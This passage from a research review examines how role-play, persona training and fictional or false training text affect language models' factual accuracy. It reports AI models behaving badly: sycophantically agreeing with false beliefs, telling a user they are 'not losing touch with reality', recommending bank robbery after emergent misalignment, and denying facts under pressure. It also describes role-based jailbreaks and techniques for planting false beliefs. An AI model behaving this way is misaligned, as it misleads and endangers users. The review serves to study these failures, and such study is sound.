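The results could also depend on where the researchers took the reading. A model can represent a user's statement as false while preparing to agree with it in character. When the model processes its own "Yes", the activations may also reflect whether that is the reply it is supposed to give. However, Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their analysis with the statements in the model's turn, and the results did not change significantly. Moving a statement from the user's turn to the model's is therefore not enough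 to produce a reversal, although an isolated statement still differs from an answer in the middle of an argument. The choice of layer doesn't explain the reversal either, because Lampinen and colleagues found it from about a third of the way through the network onwards.

The probe's training is a less convincing explanation. The opposite-day examples should have made Lampinen and colleagues' probe more robust than one trained on plain statements, but they came from an obvious game. A probe that can identify true statements during such a game may not be able to when the model plays a character who sincerely believes in chakras, just as the factual probes failed when the model pretended to be dishonest.

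The two studies partly agree. Probe readings for general facts stayed much the same after the conversations, and ordinary persona fine-tuning barely changed them even for false claims that the character believed. A role prompt seems to leave most of the model's representation of the truth in place, while a long argument in character can change the readings on its subject. To find the cause, someone could have Llama defend the aether as Darwin for ten turns, then apply both kinds of probe to the user's statements and the model's own answers.

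### How a conversation pulls a model away from the assistant

Nobody has to assign a role for a conversation to change the character that a model is playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to measure this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations in each role while it answered the same 240 questions. They also recorded its activations as the default assistant. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

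assistant axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the roles

Projecting a new reply's activations onto this axis shows how close the model is to its default character. Roles such as consultant and analyst are near the assistant's end, while ghost and bard are near the other. When prompted to be an economist, Qwen said that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant's end, the same prompt led it to claim that it was born in São Paulo.

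Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen told a simulated user who was becoming convinced of a new theory of AI consciousness, "You're not losing touch with reality." None of the models tested was among the most advanced.

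The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A request for a checklist tends to produce an assistant-like reply even late in a strange conversation, while a demand to know what the model feels tends to produce a less assistant-like one. The probe readings similarly swung quickly when Gemma argued both sides of the consciousness debate.

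*Many Are My Names* (2026) found internal features that made a model's output more like a narrative and also moved its activations between the default assistant and a role-play persona. Role-play and story writing may therefore share some internal mechanisms, but they could still affect factual answers to different degrees.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to hold a model near its default character, which they call activation capping. At several layers, they changed the activations h using the rule

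h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The rule changes the model's position only when it falls below τ, moving it back to τ. In Qwen and Llama, the rule cut harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

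None of this measures whether a model becomes less accurate as it moves away from the assistant. Lu and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, only to check that capping did no damage, and they did not give it to the models at the end of the therapy or philosophy conversations. They did measure a link with harm. Replies further from the assistant's end of the axis tended to come before more harmful answers, but an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon did more harm. Distance from the assistant is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answers themselves.

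*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to testing accuracy. It compared 23 models' replies to questions after real coding sessions, some of them thousands of steps long, with their replies after meaningless text of the same length. After the coding sessions, 17 models sounded noticeably less like a typical assistant. For example, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. The study also asked 22 of the models five simple factual questions, such as the capital of France and 7 times 8, and 21 of those models showed no difference. But the score measured how much each reply sounded like an assistant, not whether it was correct, and the questions were too easy to reveal a small loss of accuracy.

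## Does training a model into a character make it less accurate?

A role set by a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation, but character training affects every answer the model gives. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the main trade-offs of character training are still unknown. In one reassuring example from the book, versions of Llama 3.1 8B with sarcastic, caring, casual and poetic characters were asked where to buy steroids. They answered in different styles, but the training did not change the decision to decline.

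Researchers disagree about whether models also stay accurate after this kind of training. Most of the dispute is about training models to be warm. A warm character, like an expert persona, doesn't have to say anything false. But some people agree with their friends to keep the peace, and a model may have learned to do the same from them.

### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models (the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o) on chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style. The replies came from 1,617 conversations in ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 replies in those conversations with more empathy, informality and validation,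 under instructions to keep the meaning and the facts exactly the same.

They tested the models before and after training with 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, whose medical exam questions they reworded as queries about a relative. They also used 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the models' free-text answers. The researchers left out refusals so that the results would describe only false answers, except on the disinformation prompts, where declining was the right response.

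Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA, and by 7.4 points overall. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question, since none of the four averages reaches 10. Error rates before training ranged from 4% to 35%, so even a 7-point increase is large for the tests on which the models had done well.

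The researchers also added a remark from the user to each question, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Any emotion | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |
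| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. This kind of agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, can't explain the whole effect, because the warm models also made more mistakes on trivia questions that contained no opinion to agree with.

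The warm models do not seem to have lost much knowledge. They scored about as well as before on MMLU and on school mathematics problems, apart from the small Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their accuracy fell when they wrote conversational answers, and much less when they picked from a list of options. This is only indirect evidence that they kept their knowledge, because the MMLU questions differ from the ones they answered conversationally. Showing that a warm model still had the facts would require asking it the same questions in both formats.

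### Is the warmth to blame?

Any further training can make a model worse at things the training does not cover. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they tried cold training on only the Qwen and Llama models and reported a significant difference in about 90% of comparisons, so the contrast was probably weaker in GPT-4o.

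The warm models also wrote shorter replies, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, an October 2026 response to the original study, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued that a cold model is the wrong comparison because coldness is also a change of tone. They wanted to compare the warm model with one trained on the same conversations with the tone unchanged. They collected 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, nearly ten times as many as in the original study, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the unaltered replies. They trained other copies of the models on warm versions of the same replies, rewritten using the original study's instructions.

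The table shows scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. MASK checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says is true at other times.

| Model | Training | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| | Tone unchanged | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| | Warm | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
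| | Tone unchanged | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| | Warm | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | None | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| | Tone unchanged | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | Warm | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Llama's score fell by 0.09 on TruthfulQA and 0.16 on MASK after training on replies whose tone had not been changed. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the warm models did about as well as the models trained on unchanged replies. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, the mismatch between the long, varied chats used in training and the short test questions.

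### How well each side's evidence holds up

The cold models' results rebut much of this objection. These models were trained on the same conversations, so if the conversations were harmful, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Training on the conversations might still have done harm if a direct style did enough good to cancel it out. The cold Llama 70B model did improve slightly, which suggests that a direct style can help. But the cold versions of Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o performed almost exactly like the originals, and it would be quite a coincidence if the harm and benefit had cancelled out in both. GPT-4o is weaker evidence because the researchers had to train its cold version with a lower learning rate, so each step changed the model less.

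The objection is strongest for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model that both teams trained. It had no cold version, and it was the one whose MMLU score fell, a sign of general damage. The later study gives good reason to think that much of its loss of accuracy had nothing to do with warmth.

The study by Shi and colleagues is weaker evidence about the larger models, partly because they did not train any. They also turned TruthfulQA into a choice between two answers and MedQA into a multiple-choice test. Ibrahim and colleagues had already found that warm models do well on multiple choice, so these tests could easily miss the effect. The sycophancy test that Shi and colleagues used could barely show a decline either, since the untrained Llama resisted the user's opinion in only 3.7% of cases. TriviaQA is the closest match, because in both studies the models had to produce the answer themselves. On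 that test, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 scored 0.04 lower than the versions with unchanged replies, which is close to the original finding, but the warm DeepSeek model scored 0.09 higher. With 500 questions, a gap of 0.04 could be chance.

The unchanged replies are also an imperfect control. They are old ChatGPT answers, whereas the warm replies had been rewritten, which may have improved them in other ways. That might be why Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after training on the unchanged replies but rose to 0.41 after training on the warm ones. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of their warm replies with the originals, so the rewriting may also have softened or removed facts in the training data without their noticing.

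A fairer test, which neither team ran, would use one model to rewrite every reply in warm, cold and neutral tones, then train a large model on each set of replies and ask it open-ended questions.

Prompting a model to be warm can also lower its accuracy, and because no training takes place, distribution shift from training cannot cause that drop. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions into system prompts instead of training on them, the losses were smaller and less consistent, though they reached 14 points for Qwen2.5 32B when the user stated a wrong belief. Shi and colleagues found that a similar prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 0.732 to 0.620. But their baseline prompt asked for direct answers, and the scoring required a match with the answer key, which favours a terse reply. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones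 gave the best TriviaQA score of all, so the loss looks avoidable.

### Warm training on better-matched data

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that covered the abilities they planned to test, including mathematics, medicine, safety and emotional support. GPT-4o wrote a warm answer to each. After this training, Llama's scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA stayed at 0.74, 0.66 and 0.59. A warm tone therefore doesn't have to reduce factual accuracy, at least on these tests. But the examples came from the training portions of standard datasets, many of them closely related to the tests. This helped the scores and could have hidden a small loss of accuracy from the warm tone.

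Llama's MASK score, however, fell from 0.50 to 0.27, Qwen3's from 0.31 to 0.22 and DeepSeek's from 0.68 to 0.55. The team also trained versions whose tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, firm against flattery, professional for medicine and warm only for emotional support. These scored higher on MASK than the uniformly warm versions in all three models, by 0.15, 0.29 and 0.07. Both versions used the same prompts, so the data mismatch that Shi and colleagues blame for the earlier losses does not explain this gap well. The subject-specific versions were also trained on examples of firm disagreement, which may have raised their scores as much as uniform warmth lowered the others.

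MASK scores should be read with some caution, because the test has only 125 items and scores on it varied widely in the other experiment, where Qwen3's doubled after training on ordinary chats. But a fall of 0.23 is well beyond chance, and it fits poorly with the paper's statement that warmth is "not the root cause". The paper's discussion of the results is more careful and accepts that both the data and the tone contributed.

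The two teams' findings on sadness also differ. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each of 1,664 test items. Llama's TriviaQA score fell by 0.04 in the original model and by 0.05 in the version with matched warm training, so warmth made almost no difference to how much the emotional remarks lowered the score. The experiment did not replicate the earlier one, because the reported scores combine all four emotions and the models were trained on different data. The largest drop was in the original Llama's medical reasoning score, which fell from 0.43 to 0.29. In some of those cases, the model referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering, which is an abstention rather than a false statement.

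In a preliminary experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly for empathy. Here too, the model became more empathetic and worse at recalling facts. The experiment was a single run with one model.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, raise the same question about safety. They report that training models to be warm makes them easier to jailbreak, and ask whether the cause is empathy or the way researchers build the data. In their alternative data, the simulated users are disagreeable, and the model answers them warmly while trying to calm them. This separates being kind to someone from going along with them, which ordinary friendly chat tends to combine. The same approach would be worth trying for factual accuracy, using training examples in which a warm reply corrects a mistake.

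### Measuring a character trait inside the model

Training can unintentionally change a model's character, so developers want to predict the change. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery, malice or making things up.

As Lambert describes the method, it starts from the name of a trait and a short description. For hallucination, the description in *Steering at the Source* (2026) is of a model that fabricates details to seem more knowledgeable when it is uncertain. A language model uses the description to write pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers average its activations over each answer at a chosen layer. Like the assistant axis, the persona vector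 is the difference between two averages:

v = average activations when showing the trait − average activations when suppressing it

Changing the activations from h to h + αv, where v is the vector, strengthens the trait when α is positive and weakens it when α is negative. Lambert writes that with the hallucination vector, a small positive α produces slight embellishment and a large one produces invented scientific findings. This helps check that the direction affects what the model writes rather than merely correlating with it.

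Researchers can use the vector to predict how strongly the trait will appear in an answer, by measuring the activations at the last word of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They can also use it to screen training data, by measuring how far each example lies from the model's usual behaviour along the vector. Lambert reports that this screening finds harmful examples that text-based filters miss.

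The third use is to prevent a model from learning to hallucinate. Researchers add the hallucination vector to the model's activations during training. Training on data that contain invented facts would normally change the weights until the model produced such facts by itself. Because the vector already makes the model more likely to produce them, training changes the weights less, and the model's behavior is closer to what it was before training once the researchers stop adding the vector.

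A hallucination vector tracks only one cause of false answers. A warm model that agrees that the Earth is flat is flattering the user, so the sycophancy vector is more likely to register the error. Both vectors might miss a common misconception that the model learned as fact. Low readings would be encouraging, but developers would still need to check the answers against the facts.

### From bad advice to a bad character

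Training a model on wrong answers can have stranger effects than training it on friendly ones. Researchers first found emergent misalignment when they trained GPT-4o on code with security holes and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary bad advice has the same effect. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each.

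Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers had a similar effect. Some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

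To look for the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training, and added each to the original GPT-4o's activations to see which made it misbehave. Ten stood out, and the strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Several of the others respond to sarcasm and satire.

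Their explanation resembles Joshi and colleagues' idea of an untruthful persona. When developers train a model on terrible advice, it can easily fit the data by strengthening a kind of speaker it learned in pretraining, which also strengthens that speaker's other habits. The speed of recovery fits this explanation. A model trained on insecure code recovered almost completely after only 120 examples of secure code, and nearly as well after 120 examples of good health advice. A model could not relearn much medicine or ethics from 120 snippets of code, so it must have still been able to behave as it had before. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully disappeared after longer retraining.

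A feature can also make a model more harmful without making it less accurate. Adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but did not make it more factually incorrect, whereas adding one of the satire features could. This may be because a villain can still know what is true, while satire often works by stating the opposite.

Models trained on different kinds of bad data don't all take on the same persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal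 advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned one, even though the legal and security advice versions gave a harmful answer to more than 90% of test questions at least once in ten tries. A model's own account is therefore a poor way to tell whether its character has changed.

### Less factual as well as more harmful?

Most studies of emergent misalignment report only how often a model gives harmful answers, which is a poor measure of factual accuracy. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviours separately in eight open models. They trained each model on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, including bad financial advice, wrong mathematics and insecure code. The hallucination test used 400 questions with reference answers, half of them from TruthfulQA. Two other models judged the replies, and the researchers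 excluded refusals and incoherent answers. They also removed questions on subjects covered by the training data, so a model trained on bad financial advice was not penalised for giving bad financial advice.

They report each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave false answers to 20% of questions before training and 52% after, the shift is 0.32 / 0.80, or 0.4. The deception test pressures a model to deny a fact it has been told is true. The last column gives the average change on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

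| Model | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.64 | −6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.41 | +1.0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.58 | −5.9 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 | +0.6 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.59 | +1.3 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.43 | +0.3 points |
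| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.2 points |

Six of the eight models became clearly less factual on subjects outside their training. Lost ability is unlikely to be the reason for most of them. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of false answers rose by two fifths of the largest possible increase, while its capability scores hardly changed. Ministral's result is less clear because it also lost nearly 7 points of capability, so its true change in behaviour may be smaller than the table shows.

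Domingues and colleagues also used a better control than either side in the warmth dispute. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same questions with good answers. Those copies barely changed on the eight behaviours, so the wrong answers caused the damage, not the extra training. It remains unclear whether the models took on an unreliable character or learned something simpler, such as a habit of giving wrong answers. That habit alone would raise the hallucination score, but it would not lead a model to propose robbing a bank.

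Harmful and false answers usually increased together. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, the standard measure of harmful answers accounted for 77% of the variation in hallucination but only 28% of the variation in deception. This is consistent with the finding that the toxic persona doesn't affect factual accuracy, because the OpenAI team added one feature at a time, whereas training on bad advice strengthens several at once, including the satirical ones.

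The averages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers trained each combination only once and many models became less coherent. For Qwen3 8B, the share of coherent answers fell by more than 26 points, and the hallucination score covers only the answers that were still coherent.

The two newest models showed no increase in hallucination. For Qwen3.8 27B, this may reflect the training method more than the model, because the method left part of its unusual architecture unchanged. Gemma 4 31B answered factual questions as well as before, but became much more willing to deny a fact under pressure. The pressure test comes from MASK, as does the test on which Llama's score fell by nearly half after matched warm training, while its TruthfulQA score did not change. Testing Gemma or Llama only with plain factual questions would have missed these problems.

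## Do models learn false claims from text marked as false or fictional?

The bad advice in the emergent misalignment experiments carried no warning, but much of the false text that developers train models on has some sign that it is false or fictional. A novel has a title page, and a role-play transcript often opens with an instruction to play a part. Several researchers have tested whether such framing in the training text stops a model from learning the claims as facts.

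### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers describe a world in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model turns the description into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train a chat model to predict the text.

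They planted 24 claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news events to subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and egregious ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law). To measure belief, they asked questions and had another model judge which version of the facts each answer fitted:

belief rate = answers that fit the false claim / answers that fit either the false claim or the truth

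If 12 of 20 answers fit the false baking temperature, 3 fit the true one and 5 fit neither, the belief rate is 12/15, or 80%, because answers that fit neither are left out. Some questions tested the claim indirectly, by asking for smart-oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. In others, the researchers put the model under pressure by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer with what it actually believed, or by having Claude argue against the claim for four turns.

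Most planted claims survived all this, though the egregious ones were fragile. Slocum and colleagues also told a model that had not been fine-tuned on a claim to pretend it was true. That model went along with the claim on simple questions but was much worse at keeping up the pretence when told to scrutinise its reasoning, so the fine-tuned model was probably not just pretending. Truth probes also tended to classify the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims.

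A planted falsehood is an ordinary error, because the model's default belief has changed and the default assistant states the falsehood even when no role calls for it. A lie detection test like von Klinski and colleagues' would have to discard a question about the falsehood, since the model no longer answers it correctly even under the helpful-assistant prompt.

Planted beliefs do not always have the wider effects researchers hope for. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to score well) as helpful to developers. The researchers thought a model with this view might learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned, but the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

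### Adding a warning

Slocum and colleagues then labelled the training text as false. One warning said the document had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false." A longer one also listed which parts were wrong. In other versions, they instructed the model to pretend the claims were true. They then tested the model without any of these labels or instructions.

| Training text | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
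|---|---|---|
| Documents with a short or long warning | Belief fell | Little or no change |
| Chats with a warning | Belief fell | No change |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | No belief | Belief fell on the hardest test |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend | No belief | No belief |

The model could interpret the warnings, since it easily identified the labelled documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. Making the warning more conspicuous, with a line calling the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", did not stop the model from learning the plausible claims either.

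*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 8B. Some of the documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others described a non-existent dentist in Portland, 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented entities. The labelled versions had strongly worded notes before and after the text saying that none of it was true. The table shows how often the trained model treated the content as false when asked about it. The last column is for Penman's method, which changes the training process and uses unlabelled documents.

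| Subject | Unlabelled documents | Documents labelled as false | Penman's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| The dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| Novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| Other invented entities | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The average for labelled documents is about 9%. (The 30% for the dentist is uncertain by about 20 points either way.) The labels made no consistent difference. Penman calls this Negation Neglect, a term from earlier work by Mayne and colleagues, who found the same problem with behaviour. A model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden picked up the misbehaviour nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

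The warnings had little effect on the claim that Sheeran won a gold medal, even though it is absurd and warnings weakened the egregious claims in the Llama experiments. But the Sheeran claim is physically possible, and in that respect it is closer to the false news events, on which warnings also had little effect.

### Why the labels do so little

A likely reason is that fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next word, and the label barely affects that task. After a note saying that the Sheeran story is false, the model still has to predict thousands of sentences about his training and victory. Storing the story helps with all of them, while storing the fact that it is false helps only with the note. Penman similarly suspects that the label has little effect because it is so short compared with the document.

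An older experiment, in which the label did help with prediction, fits this explanation. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings. The training text included definitions of which string stood for whom, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. If a definition with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the questions and answers about xyz in the training text fitted Cleopatra. If the definition had the unreliable tag, they never fitted the person named. When the researchers then trained the model on new definitions without questions, it absorbed those with the reliable tag better, although nothing in the new text rewarded it for doing so.

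The effect was small, and in one test the model learned even better from definitions with a tag it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain. Still, the result suggests that models can learn to discount a source when other training text shows it to be wrong. A source's apparent authority may matter much less. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, the models' belief in the claims hardly changed.

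Penman's method is meant to make a model treat unlabelled documents as fiction. At each training step, the software computes a gradient, which determines how the model's weights should change. Penman trained a small network to adjust the gradients until a model trained on unlabelled documents answered like a copy that had been told in its prompt that the content was fictional. The small network then worked on new documents without retraining. For example, the trained model could still repeat what the documents said about an invented material, but added that the material did not exist. Its scores on two general tests changed by no more than the margin of error.

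A simpler method did about as well on the two subjects where Penman tried it. It trains the model simultaneously on the documents and on answers that call their content fictional. The model then treated the content as false at least 90% of the time. But somebody has to write suitable questions about every false claim, whereas Penman's network needs training only once for each model and type of label. Penman tested both methods on a single small model.

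### Training on role-play data

The instruction to pretend worked much better than a warning, at least in chats. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction directs the changes from training to a part of the model used for role-play and leaves its usual truthful character alone. Another possible explanation is that the model had little to learn, because the system prompt contained the false claims and told it to act as if they were true, which a chat model can already do. The model could therefore easily predict the answers without changing what it says when the prompt is absent. Testing this would require chats whose prompt lists the false claims as facts and doesn't mention pretending.

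Under either explanation, a developer who trains a model on role-play should make sure each training example keeps the instruction that sets up the role. Without its system prompt, a transcript of the Ptolemaic astronomer is a chat in which the assistant says the Sun circles the Earth. Slocum and colleagues found that chats plainly stating a false claim could teach it to a model as well as documents did, provided the model was trained on both sides of the conversation.

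The same reasoning may help explain why Open Character Training shifted the probe readings of historical false beliefs more than ordinary persona fine-tuning did. Open Character Training trains the model to give the character's answers without seeing the character's description. This is meant to change how the model speaks by default, and an instruction to pretend seems to prevent that change.

Belief in a false claim usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, and an ordinary collection of role-play is unlikely to repeat one falsehood that often. The risk should be greater for claims that many characters share, such as the healing power of crystals. Fiction in documents also carries more risk than role-play in chats, because instructions to pretend worked only partly in documents, and novels rarely contain them.

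### Training a model to accept what its prompt says

Planting claims one at a time is slow for researchers who want to study a model under many false beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a marked field of its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by a field stating its claim. Then they put new claims in the field and questioned the model as they would an ordinary chatbot.

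Their belief rate is stricter than the earlier one because it counts an answer only if the model acts on the claim and never mentions the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase beyond the first hundred.

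A low rate does not always mean that the model rejected the claims, because it may have used a claim and cited its source. In a smaller experiment with 40 training claims, the original model acted on the claim in 30% of answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. After training on 500 documents per claim, these figures rose to 57% and 32%. The trained model used the claims more often and, when it did, was less likely to cite the prompt.

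Ordinary fictional framing relies on abilities the model already has, and the prompt usually makes the pretence obvious. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately removed the pretence from their training documents by presenting every claim as real, and they included some true claims in the field so that it would not become a sign of falsehood. The model seems to have learned to treat claims in the field as true rather than learning the claims themselves. At the learning rate they chose, its belief in the false claims did not rise when the field was absent. The jump from 0.09 to 0.86 is therefore evidence of what training can do, and a user who asks for a story should not expect a similar effect.

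Some evidence suggests that the belief goes beyond the wording of the answers. The researchers decoded the model's activations into words as it answered and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model responded to a false claim but rare in the trained model. However, when a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, the trained model conceded more often than models with a single planted claim. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt raised its scores on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may only have learned not to mention the source.

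They also checked whether the training had damaged the model's sense of what is real. They asked whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real, and computed:

reality separation = average probability of "real" for real things − average probability of "real" for fictional things

A score of 1 means the model separates real things from fictional ones perfectly. Models with a single planted claim lost much of this ability, while the model trained to trust the field kept most of it. The fictional things included Hogwarts, which the original model identifies as fictional. It probably learned to do so from the many pages in ordinary pretraining data that discuss Hogwarts as part of a story. The false documents in these experiments did not include pages of this kind.

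### Villains in the pretraining text

To test how fiction affects a model's factual knowledge, researchers would have to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with fiction and one without. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) did this on a small scale with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Adding novels to Wikipedia text improved BERT's predictions of words like "you" and "could" in Wikipedia articles, but proper names were among the words it predicted worst. Both versions trained on 2 billion words, so the one with novels presumably saw less of Wikipedia, which could explain its poor predictions of names. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, inserted fictional facts into the pretraining text but left studying their effects to future work.

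In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on harmful advice and looked for internal features that became more active, much as the OpenAI team had done to find the toxic persona. Strengthening one of these features in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. This feature normally activates in response to attempts to make a chatbot "evil" or "uncensored".

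The researchers ran a million web pages through the models to find out what kind of text such features might come from, and ranked the pages by each feature's average activity per token. The top pages included stories and fan pages about villains, along with accounts of domination and control. Many were nonfiction, commonly blogs and opinion posts. Some features responded to sarcasm on almost any subject.

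This kind of attribution shows what a feature responds to, but not what created it. A feature for villainy would be active on stories about villains no matter what text the model had learned it from. The four models' pretraining data are not public, so Vetter and colleagues used a similar open collection, and nobody knows whether the models were trained on those particular pages. A direct test would remove such pages before pretraining and check whether the feature still formed, but the researchers could not afford to run one.

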